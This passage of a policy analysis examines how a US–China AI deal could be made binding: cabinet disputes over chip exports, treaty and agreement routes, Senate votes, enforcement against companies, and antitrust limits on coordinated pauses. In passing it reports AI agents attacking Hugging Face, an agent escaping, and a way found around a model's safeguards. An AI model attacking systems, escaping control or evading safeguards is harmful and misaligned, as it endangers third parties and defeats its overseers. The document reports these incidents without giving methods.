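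### The dispute over Megaspeed

In November a dispute within the administration over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, tested the extent of Bessent's authority. American officials suspected the company of passing some of the chips to China. Megaspeed has said it takes its duty to obey American export laws extremely seriously. Several agencies wanted to put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods.

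Commerce had not acted. Curi and Caputo reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (2026) that, according to unnamed officials, Bessent confronted Lutnick about this in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. Lutnick reportedly replied that he did not know why the company was missing from the list and would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson said the conversation did not take place.

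The departments did disagree about listing Megaspeed. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and Greer's office had supported the listing for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (*Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*, an Associated Press report in La Nación). Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings. The committee's other members include State, Defense and Energy, and it consults the Treasury only when appropriate. So Bessent, the president's lead negotiator with China, had no direct control over one of the measures that mattered most to China.

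Three days later Trump acknowledged the split, saying that one of the two men wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. He said Lutnick might have delayed the listing to avoid one, and that he would not dismiss him. Asked which view was right, Trump did not choose. Oddly, Bessent, who was in charge of cooperation with China on AI, was also the one demanding tougher action over chips.

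The new chip rule, which the Treasury and the NSC had written for Commerce, came out the same day. So Bessent had gained influence over policy that Commerce normally controls. Mint reported that when CNBC asked him on 20 November about disagreements in the cabinet, he said, "I think we're all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

Those instructions were not always clear, even in Bessent's own account. On 13 November he said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. A week later he described the H200, which is more powerful, as the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He may have misspoken the first time, but a Chinese negotiator who took that statement literally would have misunderstood American policy.

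No public report shows another official contradicting Bessent on incident warnings or human control of weapons. He can plausibly speak for the whole administration on those subjects for as long as Trump lets him, but he cannot yet do so on chips. A promise that CAISI would share its methods with its Chinese counterparts would also need Lutnick's cooperation.

Chinese officials believe divisions within the administration are driving the latest chip restrictions, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of the administration before the Miami summit. If Chinese officials expect a better answer from Lutnick or Trump, they have less reason to make concessions to Bessent.

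## Who can bind the United States, and for how long

Even if Bessent, Lutnick and Trump all wanted the same deal with China, Trump would still have to choose its legal form. The form determines how much say Congress has, whether American companies must obey the deal, and how easily the next president can leave it.

Suppose that in March 2027 Trump promises Xi that for five years nobody in the United States will train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and Xi promises the same for China. Neither government has proposed such a cap, but it is a good test case because it would restrict private companies and outlast Trump's term, which ends on 20 January 2029.

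### The four legal routes

| Route | Who must consent besides the president | Effect on domestic law | Time to make | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Sometimes direct, but often Congress must also pass a law | Months or years | By giving notice, probably without asking the Senate |
| Agreement authorised by Congress | Majorities in both houses and, in practice, 60 senators | Whatever the authorising law provides | Usually months | By giving notice, though only Congress could repeal the law |
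| Agreement by the president alone | Nobody | Little, unless an existing law supports it | Days | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | Nobody | None | Days | By dropping it |

Under the Constitution's Treaty Clause, a president may make treaties with the Senate's consent, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed in the Senate with 61 votes to 38, five short of two thirds. The House of Representatives has no vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president can still decline to ratify the treaty afterward. New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, took ten months from signature to entry into force, which is quick.

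Congress can instead authorise an agreement by ordinary law. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way, and Richard Nixon used the same method in 1972 for a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. According to a Department of Justice legal opinion, Congress can also authorise an agreement that substantially changes the country's duties under an earlier arms control treaty.

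A president who acts alone relies on existing treaties or on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers. The State Department has cited Article II as its only authority for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the agreement creating the Board of Peace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The paper notes that lawyers have disputed how far this power extends and that the courts have said little about it.

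Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* (2021), officials may not "obligate" the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. It is unclear whether this covers a cap on training runs. A model that writes contracts is not an armament in the ordinary sense, but the Pentagon also uses commercial models, and a model like Mythos can find flaws that let attackers into an enemy's networks. The case for applying the act would be strongest if the cap also covered models the military trained for itself.

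A president determined to avoid Congress could argue that the prohibition does not cover an agreement resting on the Constitution alone, because it applies to action taken under "this chapter or any other Act". He could also make a political commitment, which creates no legal obligation. In September 1991, without a treaty, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later.

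### What Congress has to be told

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the text of binding agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. A 2022 amendment extended the duty to political commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The secretary must now report both kinds every month and publish most of them within about four months. The State Department has reported political commitments including a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and an understanding among several countries on responsible military use of AI.

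The act appears in the U.S. Code under *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. It bars anyone from signing a binding agreement for the United States without first consulting the secretary of state, so Bessent would have to consult Marco Rubio's department before concluding one. The secretary must also tell Congress which new laws or regulations the government expects to need, so the administration would have to say whether it believed it could already make companies obey the training cap.

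The act might not cover the Shenzhen understanding on military AI at all. Officials must put binding oral agreements into writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit requirement for oral political commitments. The act also exempts political commitments that rest on the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The incident channel would be easier to exempt if an intelligence agency ran it than if the Treasury did.

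The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can bring a political commitment, however minor, under the act by requesting it in writing, unless the Pentagon and intelligence exemption applies. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this in April 2025 for arrangements to detain deported people in El Salvador, and the secretary later handed over the diplomatic notes. Democrats could therefore request any written terms of the incident channel now, before they take control of Congress.

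### The votes from January 2027

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November midterm elections, giving them a 56–44 majority in the new Congress (WFTV, *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska*, 2026). Alaska certified the last of these results on 23 November (Gooding, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, 2026). Democrats also won the House, with at least 228 of its 435 seats and 68 races still uncalled (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026).

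If all 100 senators voted, Trump would need 67 votes to make the cap a treaty: all 56 Democrats (including two independents who sit with them) and 11 Republicans. An authorising law needs only a simple majority to pass, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats and four Republicans would be enough. A Democratic House could pass the same bill without any Republican votes.

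These counts assume that all the Democrats would agree, which is doubtful. On 23 September, 17 senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier AI, with technical verification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. All 17 were Democrats, and they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in advanced AI development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. The 17 are fewer than a third of the coming Democratic majority, and several of its new members won in conservative states such as Texas, Kansas and Mississippi.

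Republicans who have spoken on the subject mostly want the United States to stay ahead of China. Senator Steve Daines supported Trump's meetings with Xi but wanted the United States to keep its lead, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). In July Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick for tighter export controls, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. Many Democrats also want to keep the lead. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the goal had support from both parties at a hearing in June. A shared ceiling that let Chinese companies catch up would therefore face opponents in both parties.

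Trump might still win over 11 Republicans more easily than a Democratic president would. In 1988 a Democratic Senate voted 93 to 5 for Ronald Reagan's treaty with Gorbachev banning intermediate-range missiles. In December 2010 only 13 Republicans joined the Democratic caucus's 58 senators in approving Barack Obama's New START treaty. Senators who distrust an agreement with a rival may accept it from a president of their own party who is not seen as soft on that rival. But Reagan spent years building support for arms control, and Trump has not yet explained what his "joint guardrails" are.

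### If a company sued

Suppose the United States and China have made their promises, and an American developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The government tells the developer to stop, and the developer asks a federal court to rule that the government has no power to do so.

Even if the Senate had approved a treaty, the company might win. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of about 50 Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's order bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. The United States had a duty under international law, but the treaty's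 promise to comply was a commitment to future action, which American courts could not enforce unless Congress made it domestic law.

The court would therefore look closely at the wording of an AI treaty. If each country undertook to "take the necessary measures" against oversized training runs, the company could argue that Congress had not yet taken any. A treaty that directly forbade anyone to train such a model would give the government a better case, but the government would still need a law to impose criminal penalties. Congress can take a long time, by the standards of AI, to pass one. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and passed the law to carry it out 18 months later, in October 1998.

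If Congress had authorised the agreement and written the cap into the same law, the company would have to argue that the law was unconstitutional. It might claim that training a model is protected speech. The government would cite the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in January 2025, which rejected TikTok's free-speech challenge to a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market.

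The company would have its best chance if Trump had acted alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because no law allowed the seizure. The government would rely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter had agreed to move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that Iran owed more than $3 million, objected, and the Supreme Court upheld the agreement.

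An emergency powers law authorized part of what Carter had done. For the rest, the justices relied on a long history of presidents settling such claims with Congress's acceptance. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* notes the Court's reasoning that Congress may "invite" a president to act alone by staying silent. Congress has been fairly silent on frontier AI too, but it has no history of letting presidents decide how large a computation a private company may run. Unless an existing law gave the government that power, the company would probably win.

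A political commitment would give the company nothing to challenge. The company could carry on until an official tried to stop it, and the official would need authority from a source other than the commitment.

### A successor in January 2029

Suppose the next president thinks the cap helps China and wants to drop it at once. If the cap is a political commitment, the new president can announce that it no longer applies or stop observing it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. Biden's dialogue in Geneva ended without an announcement.

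If a later president wanted to leave a treaty, the only delay would probably be its notice period, often three to 12 months. When Carter recognised the government in Beijing, he gave a year's notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's consent. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he did. Four justices thought it was a political dispute that courts should not settle, and a fifth thought it was premature because Congress as a body had not confronted the president. The treaty ended on schedule, and presidents have since ended other treaties on their own.

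Congress tried to prevent this for NATO with a December 2023 law that forbids a president to leave the alliance without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But the Justice Department had concluded in 2020 that only the president has the power to withdraw, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* explains. The courts have not resolved the conflict. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) argues that a president who defied such a law would be acting with his power at its "lowest ebb", a phrase from the 1952 steel seizure case. Congress could put a similar rule into an AI law, but China could not count on a court to enforce it.

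A domestic law capping training runs would be harder to remove. Even if a later president left the agreement, the cap would remain until Congress repealed it, and 41 senators could normally block a repeal by refusing to end debate. A political commitment would give China no legal claim, but if it were backed by such a law, it could restrict American companies for longer than a treaty alone.

Congress might weaken that protection by writing the law to lapse if the agreement ended, because it would not want to restrict American companies after China had stopped restricting its own. A president could then remove the cap by leaving the agreement. Congress could avoid this by making the law lapse only if China broke its promise or withdrew first, but someone would have to decide whether that had happened.

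The other weakness is that a president can choose not to enforce a law. After the TikTok ruling, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to act against the companies that kept the app running, and he extended the order several times. An AI company might hesitate to rely on a similar order for a training run costing billions, because a later administration could still prosecute it. If the company went ahead anyway, the model would already exist by the time that administration could act.

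### What Americans think

In the main polls from September and October 2026, pollsters asked Americans about slowing down AI and about competing with China, usually in separate questions. They do not appear to have asked whether Americans would accept limits on AI that China also accepted.

In a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* They also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September asked what should happen to the development of powerful AI while its safety was assessed. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted to pause it, 47% to slow it, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to speed it up. But 69% thought it important to keep competing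 with China.

Concern about the pace of AI is common in both parties, though more so among Democrats. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China.

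Support for slowing AI down weakens when a poll question mentions the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents in Politico's September poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind. By contrast, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet sympathetic to the bill, and poll support for any bill depends heavily on how the pollster describes it.

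A mutual cap would remove much of the drawback in Politico's question, because China would be slowing down too. Public support might therefore be higher than in that poll. But many people would doubt that China was keeping its promise, and some would object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Pollsters could usefully ask half their sample about a specific mutual limit, explaining how each country would check the other, and ask the other half about the same limit on the United States alone.

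### How opposition at home affects the bargaining

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game played on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also has to win approval at home. Putnam called all the possible deals that would win this approval a negotiator's "win-set." Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

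Suppose the two sides accept 10²⁷ FLOP as the ceiling for American companies but are still bargaining over a lower ceiling for Chinese ones. China will accept anything from 3 × 10²⁶ upwards. Trump would like a low number but would sign at anything up to 10²⁷. If he could decide alone, the deal could fall anywhere between those limits, and China would push for the top. Now suppose 67 senators would approve a Chinese ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ at most. Trump can truthfully tell Xi that a higher number would fail in Washington, and the range shrinks to between 3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶. Opposition in the Senate has improved the American bargain, but if the senators would accept no more than 2 × 10²⁶, there would be no deal.

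The same opposition makes a promise less reliable if the president bypasses the Senate. Trump could sign alone at 8 × 10²⁶, but Congress would refuse to pass a law enforcing the American cap, and a company could challenge the cap in court. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot. Woodrow Wilson helped to found the League of Nations after the First World War, but the Senate refused its consent and the United States never joined. China would have reason to give less in return for a promise that might end the same way.

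The president's freedom to act alone also makes it harder for him to use the Senate as an excuse. If Trump tells Xi that the Senate will not accept more than 5 × 10²⁶, Xi can answer that Trump does not need to ask the Senate. The excuse is more convincing if Trump has publicly committed to a treaty or a law, or if senators have put their limits in writing. The 17 senators' letter helps him a little because it asks for verification. A letter from 40 senators stating the highest Chinese ceiling they would accept would help far more, since 34 votes are enough to defeat a treaty.

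### What American states can agree with China

The Constitution forbids a state to make any treaty, so China could not make one with California, even though most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. A state may make a lesser "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power, but only with the consent of Congress. In practice, courts have not required consent for some arrangements, especially those that are non-binding or do not threaten federal authority.

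California used this freedom with China in September 2013, when Governor Jerry Brown signed a memorandum on climate change with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Trump's first administration sued California in 2019 over a closer partnership, an agreement to link its carbon market with Quebec's. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020, finding that the arrangement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. The ruling came from a trial court, though, and Quebec is a less sensitive partner than China.

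On AI, California could probably sign a similar memorandum with a Chinese ministry on how to classify incidents. It could also adopt the same safety standards as China in its own laws. But it could not promise that the United States would follow them, and federal export controls would limit what technical information it could share. A California cap on training runs would apply only within the state, so companies could train their models in Texas data centres instead.

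The federal government can override state laws that conflict with its foreign policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies, because the law interfered with foreign policy that presidents had pursued through agreements with European governments. Congress could go further and forbid states to regulate AI at all. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell, who signed the September letter on China, claims credit for stopping it.

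## Whether the government could make AI companies comply

Private companies own the frontier AI models, employ the people who build them and control most of the computing power, so in an agreement with China, Washington would be promising how Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few others will behave. When Richard Nixon agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of American missile launchers, he could keep the promise by giving orders, because the launchers belonged to the armed forces. Asia Society calls AI the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated.

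Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough (Chen). If Trump promised Xi the five-year cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs, Xi could reasonably ask which official would stop a company that exceeded it.

### Testing before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the government examine a frontier model before the public can use it, but companies can decline to take part. PBS reported that Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier version and did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

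Under the order, a developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

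The government cannot veto a release at any of these steps. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or publishing a model, so a company could learn that its model was alarmingly good at hacking and release it the next day. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered model. The order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main hacking laws require intent, so they are easier to apply to a human criminal than to a company whose AI agents broke in without being told to.

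Leading companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules. The government kept the resulting framework private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Secrecy may protect American hacking methods, but it leaves Bessent with little evidence to show Chinese negotiators that the tests are strict.

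### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration treated Anthropic much more harshly. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous questions about hacking and biology. Another American company then told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

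Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. Four days later he wrote that exports of either model no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. If so, the limit presumably depended on an understanding with Anthropic, since Lutnick's letter had ended the licence requirement.

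Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Commerce often sends such letters to stop sales of chips to suspect buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for a letter that covered every foreigner in the world.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had not previously controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its underlying files or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In June Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the withdrawal of the order probably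 left the court little to decide.

Export law can therefore help the government keep a promise to keep a dangerous model away from foreign criminals, at least until a court blocks its use. It could not enforce the training cap, because a company could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP using American staff and sell it only to American customers without exporting anything.

Companies may still cooperate for fear of another letter. On 26 June another developer agreed, at the government's request, to offer its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. But a company that gives in to one commerce secretary may refuse the next, so such pressure is a weak basis for a five-year promise to China.

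### Contracts and emergency powers

The government can also set conditions on the AI it buys. In July 2025 Trump barred agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias", CIO Dive reported. An agency could similarly buy only from companies that report serious incidents within a day, or even only from those that stay below a training cap.

A company that disliked the conditions could give up its government contracts, which are small next to the billions of dollars it can cost to train a frontier system. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government can add to the pressure by warning others against a supplier, as the Pentagon did in February 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation may have hurt Anthropic, but it did not stop the company from developing Mythos and Fable.

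The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives the government broader powers. A president can use it to make companies put defence orders first and to direct materials and facilities to defence needs. The government can also use it to demand information from industry. President Biden used the act in October 2023 to order developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their security measures and safety test results. Trump revoked that order.

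A president could probably restore the reports without a new statute. That would help the government discover a breach of the cap, but stopping the training would be harder. Officials might argue that advanced chips are scarce and that the government may therefore direct chips away from oversized training runs. The company would answer that Congress passed the act to increase defence production, not to let the government forbid a product. Congress also renews most of the act's powers for limited periods, so a president could not count on having them for five years.

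### The White House Accord

The Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September goes further into the companies' internal workings than the June order does, but it is not legally enforceable. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

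Each signatory promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from unintentionally entering other systems. An internal team would check the controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. A company could comply by using a lenient auditor, and could comply fully while training a model ten times larger than the cap would allow.

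The administration has since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. China will be able to see whether the companies announce these steps on time, but not whether the auditors are competent.

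The Accord could gain some legal weight indirectly. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), voluntary commitments of this kind may shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a runaway agent damaged a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could point out that the developer had skipped checks its competitors carried out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also treat a false claim about having an auditor as deceptive, though this, like the hospital's lawsuit, would come after the damage.

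### What a new law would have to add

Congress could pass a statute giving the government the power it lacks to stop a training run. To enforce the cap, the statute would have to define a run so that no company could evade the limit by dividing the run among several data centres or calling the second half "fine-tuning". It would also have to make companies report large runs in advance, and give an office with technical staff the power to inspect those runs and order them stopped.

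The penalties would need to be large. If a company expected an oversized model to bring in an extra $2 billion, and thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to make the attempt unprofitable on average. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. Seizing the model, or making executives criminally liable, might deter a rich company more effectively.

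Simpler promises need less legislation. The US government could agree to pass on warnings that companies volunteer without any new law, but it would need a federal reporting requirement like California's to guarantee that it received them. It could also exchange its own testing methods under existing law. It could not promise that every frontier model would go through its tests, because it cannot require companies to submit their models.

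### Promises by the companies

Since the companies control the models, they might promise restraint themselves. Many people who build AI want a way to slow down together. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

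The statement does not commit anyone to slow down. Employees could go further by refusing to work on an unsafe model. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. But such a threat works only if rivals don't quickly hire people to do the same work, and each company fears falling behind. OpenAI's Leo Gao, who signed the statement, said developers had to "coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

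Anthropic has come closest to a conditional promise. In June it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier, including companies in more than one country, verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Its wording, "We expect that we would", is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who was ahead.

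Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps that would not halt development. Companies would first give independent evaluators access like an employee's, then coordinate on pace, and finally seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variants within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

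David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that no coordination was needed because customers won't buy dangerous products, so companies will fix them. His argument works best when the buyer suffers the harm, but a bank attacked by somebody else's AI agent may never have been a customer of the company that built the agent.

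The American suggestion that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" against AI-linked cyberattacks would also rely on company promises. The Accord, signed nine days after the New York talks, resembles the American half of this idea. Self-policing might work for attacks that every company wants to prevent, but it would not work for a limit that one company could profit from breaking, because neither government would have committed to punishing violations.

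Several companies have paused some of their own work without waiting for rivals to do the same. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced another pause in late September after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards.

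These pauses cost money and suggest that companies will act on a danger they have seen in their own models. But OpenAI chose when to stop and will choose when to resume, so a Chinese competitor could not rely on such a pause lasting and might use the time to catch up.

### Antitrust law

If the companies agreed to pause together instead of separately, they could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead, a legal researcher, warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

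Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP for a year. A business customer could sue, claiming that the agreement had deprived it of better and cheaper models. If the court found $1 billion in harm, the companies would owe $3 billion. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the Justice Department had promised not to.

A company's legal risk grows as its promise to pause becomes more reliable. A company that pauses by its own decision is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. A written commitment with inspections and penalties is much easier to trust, but Felstead points out that those terms would also prove that an agreement exists. He considers it safer for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor who decides when to pause, though a court might still find an agreement among the companies.

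Courts may also refuse to consider the argument that competition is too dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who said they had banned competitive bidding because cheap work might endanger the public. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department antitrust official quoted by Clubic, argues however that agreements that prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and therefore promote competition. No court has decided a case like this, and few companies would want to be the first defendant.

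Most officials see little need for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also asking for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and had already been talking with them for several weeks.

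Distinguishing safety talks from limits on pace resolves much of this disagreement. Under a 2014 policy, antitrust authorities generally let competitors exchange technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the policy does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So three companies could tell each other how an agent escaped, but they would take a serious legal risk by agreeing to delay their next models because of it.

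The government could remove much of the antitrust risk. If a statute imposed the training cap, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the government would first need to find a threat to national defence, and companies would remain free to leave the agreement.

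American antitrust law would also apply to a pact that included Chinese laboratories if the pact affected American customers. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and the makers said Beijing had required them to do it. An appeals court ruled for the makers in 2021 because it did not want to punish them for obeying Chinese law. A Chinese AI company that had joined a pact voluntarily could not use that defence.

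### Directors' duties and the Logan Act

A chief executive who promises a pause must also answer to the board, whose directors have to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists these duties among the risks of a joint slowdown. But courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. A board could reasonably conclude that three months of extra testing would cost less than a disaster. The boards of Anthropic and OpenAI have even more freedom because both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

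A five-year promise would be harder. In 2003 Delaware's highest court refused to enforce a merger partly because the terms left the board no way out when a better offer arrived. A company's lawyers would therefore probably want any long commitment to include an exit clause that applied if, for instance, a foreign competitor exceeded the cap. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially last summer to sell shares to the public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Public shareholders could sue if an unexpected pause reduced that value.

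If executives took their offer to Beijing, someone would probably cite the Logan Act. Congress passed it in 1799 after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to France on his own to try to end its naval conflict with the United States. The act forbids citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum prison term is three years.

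Prosecutors have brought only two known cases under the Logan Act, in 1803 and 1852, and won neither. In 1964 a federal judge doubted that the act was clear enough to be constitutional. If Amodei told Chinese officials how Anthropic would behave under a mutual pause, he would be talking mainly about his own company. He would take a greater risk by advising Beijing how to resist American chip controls. But the main obstacle to a deal between an American company and the Chinese government is that the company cannot make commitments for its competitors or promise that Washington will permit what it has agreed to.

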